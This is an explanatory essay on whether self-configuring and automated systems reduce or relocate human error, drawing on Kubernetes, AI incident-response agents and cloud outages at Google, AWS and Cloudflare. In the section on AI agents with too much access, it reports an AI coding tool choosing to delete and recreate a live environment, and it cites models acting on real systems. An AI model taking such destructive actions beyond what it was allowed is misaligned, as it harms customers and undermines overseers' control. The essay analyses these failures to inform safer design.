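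IBM had begun to follow the advice to start with recommendations. Its WebSphere software for running web applications included an adviser that collected performance data on a test system and suggested changes, which the administrator could accept or ignore.

The main limitation of the field studies is that the administrators were managing conventional systems, so any account of what they would need from autonomic ones is a prediction, though a plausible one. The researchers also did not count errors, so the stories show how administrators make mistakes but not how often.

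### From autonomic computing to declared states

Fink and Frincke cited an expert who expected autonomic computing to be widely used within ten years. The term is now less common, but its control loop has become common.

Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, is a cluster manager, a system that runs programs across a group of computers. An engineer writes a file that declares the desired state, such as nine copies of a certain version of a web server. Kubernetes keeps comparing the file with what is running. If a computer running two of the copies breaks down, Kubernetes starts two more on other computers.

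Kubernetes can also change the number of copies when demand changes. Its basic rule is

copies needed = current copies × (current load ÷ target load),

rounded up. With eight copies at 90 percent load and a target of 80 percent, the result is 8 × 90/80 = 9, the same as in the shop example. This rule does not need a queueing model. Instead, an engineer has to choose a target load that keeps responses fast enough, along with a minimum and maximum number of copies. The load is only a stand-in for what customers care about. If a slow database is holding everything up, the web servers may have little to do while customers wait, and the rule could even remove copies.

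Intent-based networking applies a similar idea to the switches and firewalls that connect computers. An engineer states, for instance, that the payroll servers may exchange data only with the payroll database. Software translates this rule into settings for each device and checks that the devices continue to follow it. Oppenheimer and colleagues had called for tools that could generate detailed settings from a description of the whole service, and reported in 2003 that no general tool of this kind was in wide use.

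Declared states meet several of the needs in the table. Engineers can review the file before it takes effect, try it on a test system and go back to an earlier version, although this restores only the settings and not any data that the change deleted. The file also makes it easy to see the state the system is meant to reach, though not always why it has failed to reach it.

It is hard to tell how many errors these tools have prevented. Google and Microsoft could not run cloud services of this size without automation, so there is no manual version to compare them with. Both companies automate much of their cloud operations, but configuration errors still dominated the failure reports in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, and automated configuration has caused some outages.

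### AI agents that diagnose and repair

A cluster manager can restart a crashed program but cannot diagnose why it keeps crashing. Kephart considered automatic repair perhaps the most difficult part of self-healing. One approach in 2005 matched symptoms against a database of known faults and remedies, which people first had to fill. Cloud companies now offer AI agents that read logs and settings, suggest a cause and sometimes carry out the repair.

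The test set *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 reports of the kinds of real incidents such agents have to deal with, along with 911 root causes and 832 ways of limiting the damage. The incidents include configuration errors, software bugs, exhausted resources and failures that spread from one service to another.

| Source of the reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Atlassian | 429 |
| Google Cloud | 176 |
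| GitHub | 144 |
| Azure | 120 |
| Google Workspace | 81 |

This collection covers a wider range of faults than earlier ones, which often came from inside a single company, and other researchers can repeat the tests. But Atlassian supplied 45 percent of the reports, so an agent's average score would depend heavily on how well it handled Atlassian's incidents. Public reports may also have been in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer.

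The recorded causes could also be wrong. Oppenheimer and colleagues had access to the failure databases of two of the three services they studied. Operators had often filled in the forms incorrectly, and the stated cause could contradict the operators' own account of events, so the researchers had to read the accounts instead. An agent graded against the recorded causes would lose marks for giving the true cause of a badly recorded incident.

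Live systems also do not always give an agent the evidence it needs. In about a quarter of the errors that Yin and colleagues studied, the system failed without reporting a problem, so an agent that relied on error messages would have little evidence to work with, however good its reasoning.

A company deciding whether to let an agent make repairs by itself needs to know how much harm its errors do as well as how often it is right. Suppose a correct repair saves 40 minutes and a wrong one adds two hours to an outage. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time would save an average of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 120 = 24 minutes per incident. If an engineer took ten minutes to check each proposal and caught every wrong one, the average saving would be 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 minutes. Checking is slightly better at 90 percent accuracy, but above about 92 percent the company would save more time by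 letting the agent act alone.

That threshold is lower if complacent engineers miss some of the wrong proposals. But an average in minutes doesn't measure the harm from the rare repair that deletes a customer's only copy of its data, so a company should still require an engineer's consent for any irreversible action.

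## Whether self-configuration reduces human error or moves it

It is hard to tell whether self-configuring systems reduce human error, partly because people who discuss the question often run three claims together:

- People make fewer errors.
- Errors move from administrators to the people who write policies, code and models.
- Errors do less harm in total.

Each claim can be true while another is false. Suppose administrators at a company with 1,000 servers make 1,000 changes a year by hand, each to one server and each with a 1 percent chance of disabling it. The company then installs a self-configuring system, and people make ten policy changes a year instead. Each policy change also has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, but the system applies it to every server.

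| Arrangement | Changes a year | Expected errors | Servers disabled by each error | Expected server failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual changes | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Policy changes, applied everywhere at once | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Policy changes, with each faulty rollout stopped at 10 servers | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Both policy arrangements cut errors by 99 percent and move the rest to the policy writers. The middle arrangement causes ten times as many server failures as manual work, while the other causes a tenth as many. Counting failed servers probably understates the harm of the middle arrangement, because no spare servers are left when all 1,000 fail.

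The company might not discover the danger for years. A year's ten policy changes have about a 90 percent chance of containing no error, so there is an even chance that the company will go nearly seven years without one. Until then, automation will appear from the company's records to have solved the problem.

The last row of the table describes a staged rollout, in which the system applies a change to a few machines, checks that they still work, and then extends it to more. If they fail, the system returns them to their earlier settings (a rollback). The table's results for this row hold only if the checks catch every error. If missed errors reach all 1,000 servers, staged policy changes still cause fewer server failures than manual work as long as the checks miss less than about 9 percent of errors.

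### Google Cloud: staged code and instant data

Google's staged rollout did not test the code that failed on 12 June 2025. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks, among other things, that customers are within their quotas. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new quota check on 29 May, region by region. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

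Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copied policy data around the world within seconds, and the new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region. The developers had left out error handling and a feature flag, a switch that turns a new feature on gradually. Google thought the flag would have exposed the fault in testing.

It is less clear who or what entered the blank fields. Google Cloud's early notice, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update, but the full report mentions only a policy change.

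Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The developers had included an emergency switch for the new check, and engineers used it to turn the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

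### Amazon Web Services: a fault that the automation could not repair

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began without anybody entering a wrong setting. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for its DynamoDB database service, and relies on automation to update them as machines fail or join. One program, the Planner, draws up plans for distributing the traffic. Three copies of another, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

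1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in northern Virginia.

After that, no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to restore the records manually. The human error was in the design, because the Enactor checked the age of its plan only once, at the start. The error was latent until an unlikely coincidence of timing exposed it.

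The DNS fault lasted less than three hours, but the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half. When the database returned, the program that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them and fell so far behind that it made no progress. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, an automatic health check took working equipment out of service because network settings had not yet reached some new servers, and engineers turned off the automatic removal as well.

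AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It planned to turn them back on with better protection rather than have people manage the records by hand permanently.

### Cloudflare: an outage, a remedy and another outage

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its programs estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using a file of traits that a database query regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in the database's permissions, which engineers had made to improve security and reliability. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that it would list only one set of tables. Under the new permissions it also listed a second set, which raised the number of traits from about 60 to above the program's limit of 200. The automation sent the file to the whole network,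 where the program crashed instead of rejecting it.

The engineers were changing the permissions gradually, so for a while the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the team suspected an attack. The gradual change made the fault harder to recognise, because each bad file still went to the whole network at once. About three hours after the trouble began, engineers stopped the automatic updates, inserted an older file by hand and restarted the program.

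On 5 December, another rapid change of settings disrupted about 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which aimed to roll out settings in stages, as it did software, and to automate risky manual work.

One of those replacements caused the next outage, the clearest example of a relocated error among these outages. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked, until engineers wrote a program to do it. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent no value for the setting that would have selected them. The server treated this as a request for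 every block, and the program began deleting them all.

The program had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. At that rate, the full list would have taken about three and a quarter hours. The damage was limited because the program worked through the list gradually, but no automatic check would have halted it. Some customers restored their own connections through Cloudflare's website. Others had also lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's services, and engineers didn't finish restoring those until five hours after the first withdrawals.

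An employee doing the old job could have deleted the wrong block, but would probably have noticed before deleting a thousand. The automation made this large error possible while removing the chance of many small ones. Nobody has published the number of small errors, so it is impossible to tell whether the change made things worse overall.

### A generator that did not start

The controller at fault in the failure of a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 followed fixed rules and did not configure itself, but the designers' error again took the place of one that operators might have made. Google Cloud (2026) reported that staff had disconnected one of the site's two main power feeds for repairs when a fault in an underground cable cut the other. The controller should have started the diesel generators, but its sensor on the disconnected feed was on the far side of the open circuit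 breaker and still detected a voltage, so the controller treated the feed as available. A backup controller used the same logic and sensors.

Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked the transfer for the same reason. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes. Staff then connected a standby supply, which restored power to the site about an hour after the fault. Customers' services took several more hours to recover. An operator who knew about the repairs would probably have realised that the site had no power. The people who configured the controller had not included the breaker's position, yet had allowed the controller to override people who knew it.

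Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 is harder to classify. Microsoft (2026) attributed it to a dormant Windows defect, which appeared when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams and the North American peak coincided. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) dates the defect to a July update and counts 74 affected countries. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere, which *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists among the causes. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a containment system failed. The automation seems to have spread the failure, but a software defect of this kind doesn't show that an administrator's error moved to somebody else.

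### AI agents with too much access

The best-known outage blamed on an AI agent is a disputed one at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. In an article that longform.social reposted, an AWS spokesperson said the staff involved had more access than they realised.

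Both accounts can be true. A person gave the agent too much authority, and the agent used it destructively. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might also have reconsidered. Neither account establishes what the engineers asked Kiro to do, or whether they approved the deletion knowing what it involved. One of Amazon's remedies has been to add human work by requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

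*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described similar cases, in which people misconfigured a test environment and models acted on real systems.

### Which errors reviewers catch

As AI systems write more code, people's errors move from writing to reviewing. Infobae reported in October 2026 that engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Whether this reduces errors depends partly on what reviewers catch, and Cloudflare's outages suggest that reviewers catch some types of error more reliably than others.

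The code behind Cloudflare's November outage used an instruction that crashes a program when an error occurs instead of handling the error. Cloudflare has since written a rule against that instruction, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks its rules for human review. Cloudflare argues that such rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both the November and December outages. That is plausible for the November code, because a reviewer can spot the forbidden instruction without understanding the rest of the system.

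The February code passed its review. Reviewers and testers had concentrated on what would happen when a customer removed a block of addresses, rather than when a program did so alone. To find the error, they would have had to compare the code that made the request with the server code that interpreted it. The faults at Google and AWS would also have been difficult to find, because Google's depended on data that arrived two weeks later and AWS's on an unusual delay.

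The number of faults that reach customers also depends on how many changes a team makes. Suppose a team writes 1,000 changes a month, 2 percent of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. Four faulty changes then reach customers. If AI helps the team produce 5,000 changes with half the fault rate, and reviewers are as thorough as before, ten reach customers. If the reviewers have to hurry and catch only 60 percent, 20 do. The team could then accurately report that AI writes better code than people do, even though five times as many faulty changes reach customers.

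Something like this may have happened with security repairs in November 2026, when AI systems were finding flaws faster than staff could test the patches. *"A failure of implementation"* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at several large banks and the National Security Agency. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." That person therefore lacks the information to judge a patch they have the authority to approve.

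Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff could not fully test every update, but expected the problem to ease once they had worked through the underlying flaws. Leaving a flaw unpatched could also be worse than a short outage. These outages are weaker evidence than the ones at Google or AWS, because the link to patches is based on brief statements rather than a detailed account of what failed. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought that month's outages were probably unconnected.

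Surveys do not help much either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered outages from AI-written code. An organisation that makes 1,600 changes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, has an 80 percent chance of at least one outage. That is true whether people or AI wrote the code, so the figure cannot show which makes more errors.

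### The case that automation reduces error

People who edit 1,000 servers by hand will eventually set some of them differently by accident. A program applies the same setting to all of them, so an engineer who finds an error can correct it once. A program can also check every change against all of its rules at any hour.

Staged rollout and rollback address the main danger, the spread of an error. Cloudflare finished its programme in May 2026 and now releases many of its settings in steps, with automatic checks and rollback. If software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. According to Cloudflare, the change that caused the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is a company's prediction about its own product, but the reasoning is sound because the November file caused obvious failures that a health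 check would detect.

The system that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network had more than 50 such rollouts in one week. Free customers generally receive its changes first, which lowers the total harm but shifts some of it to them.

A rollback can shorten an outage even if it doesn't offer full protection. In February 2026, a faulty settings change disrupted the safety filter for Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud reported that automatic monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and that restoring the old settings and adding some capacity ended the disruption in just under two hours. Cloudflare's address outage in the same month lasted more than six hours, partly because Cloudflare had no quick way to restore the earlier state.

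Manual work can also fail on a large scale. In November 2026, the US aviation regulator halted departures nationwide. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* cites a flood of data from two sites. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that the regulator's head later told Congress a contractor had accidentally triggered the flood while trying to fix a network problem. One person's error can spread through any closely connected system, so it is unfair to assume that manual errors stay small when comparing manual work with automation.

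### The case that automation moves error

The stronger argument that self-configuration mostly moves human error is that the relocated errors have wider effects and are harder to understand than the ones they replace. There is also a human decision behind each of the main outages, but that alone proves little, because people build every computer system and an investigator can always find a human decision somewhere.

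They are wider because the parts of a system often share something that the designers overlooked. In four of the outages, the designers had separated the parts but left a link between them.

| Outage | What the designers had separated | What still linked the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | The rollout of new code, by region | Policy data copied worldwide within seconds |
| AWS, October 2025 | Three Enactors in different locations | One set of DNS records for the region |
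| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The change to the database, in steps | One file sent to the whole network |
| Google, London, October 2026 | Two controllers and two power feeds | The same logic and the same sensors |

People can also misconfigure the safeguards. Google concluded in June 2025 that a feature flag would have caught its error. But the month before, a settings change had mistakenly disabled a feature flag and contributed to problems that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

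Errors of this kind are harder to understand partly because they are rare. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, and AWS's engineers had no procedure to follow. An outage can also disable the tools needed to end it. At Cloudflare, most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on the network that had failed. At AWS, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

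AI agents could make this worse. The software developer Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only when the failure is new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that this would mean building a control system out of the most complex software people have ever made. It would also leave people with only the hardest cases, as Bainbridge warned, and they would have to work out both what had originally gone wrong and what the agent had already done. Hochstein's post is a prediction and contains no incident rates.

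The weakness of the argument that self-configuration moves human error is that it depends on conspicuous failures. AWS commits to publishing a summary only after an event with broad and significant effects, so its public reports leave out small outages and errors that its checks stopped. This makes errors seem more far-reaching than they usually are.

### Data that could decide between them

Each of the three claims needs its own measurement. To find out whether people make fewer errors, a company would have to count errors per change and per year, including those that reviewers or automatic checks caught. To find out whether errors have moved from one role to another, it would have to record who made each one (for example, an administrator, policy writer, programmer or reviewer) before and after automation. The best simple measure of harm is probably the number of customers affected multiplied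 by the length of the disruption, with lost data recorded separately.

Collecting enough cases is the hard part. In the server calculation, a company with policy changes makes one error every ten years on average. A hundred similar companies would together make about ten a year, but pooling their cases would require them to use the same definitions and disclose even small failures.

Automatic rollbacks provide data sooner, because each one that stops a real error leaves a record. If checks stopped 95 out of 100 faulty changes and the other five spread everywhere, the miss rate would be 5 percent. This is below the limit of about 9 percent in the server example, so staged policy changes would do less harm than manual work. At a miss rate of 15 percent, they would do more harm, even though people made the same number of errors.

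Companies could also run experiments. A company introducing staged rollout could give it to teams in random order, then compare harm per change between teams that have it and teams still waiting. This would show how much the safeguards contribute, and companies have to decide about safeguards anyway. It would not compare automation with manual work, which is no longer practical for a large cloud service.

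### Checks for a design

The outages suggest some checks that designers can make before they let a system change its own settings.

1. **Stage the data as well as the code.** Make sure that each stage runs the new code with realistic data, including blank and oversized entries.
2. **Treat a missing value as an error.** A deletion request with an empty field should never mean "everything".
3. **Limit the speed and size of automatic changes.** After its February outage, Cloudflare planned an automatic stop for unusually fast or broad withdrawals, and AWS planned a limit on how much capacity a failed health check could remove.
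4. **Look for what the backups share.** Two controllers with the same logic and sensors will make the same mistake.
5. **Keep the last working state, and practise returning to it.** Settings and customers' data may need separate methods of recovery.
6. **Keep the recovery tools independent of the system they repair.** Cloudflare created backup access for 18 important internal services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026.
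7. **Give programs and AI agents only the access that the job needs.** Before a person approves a change, show which systems it will affect and whether anybody can undo it.
8. **Let people overrule the automation when its sensors are wrong.** In London, this would have required a manual way to start the generators before the batteries ran out. Google has since added those steps to its emergency procedure, and staff at the site practise the procedure twice per shift.
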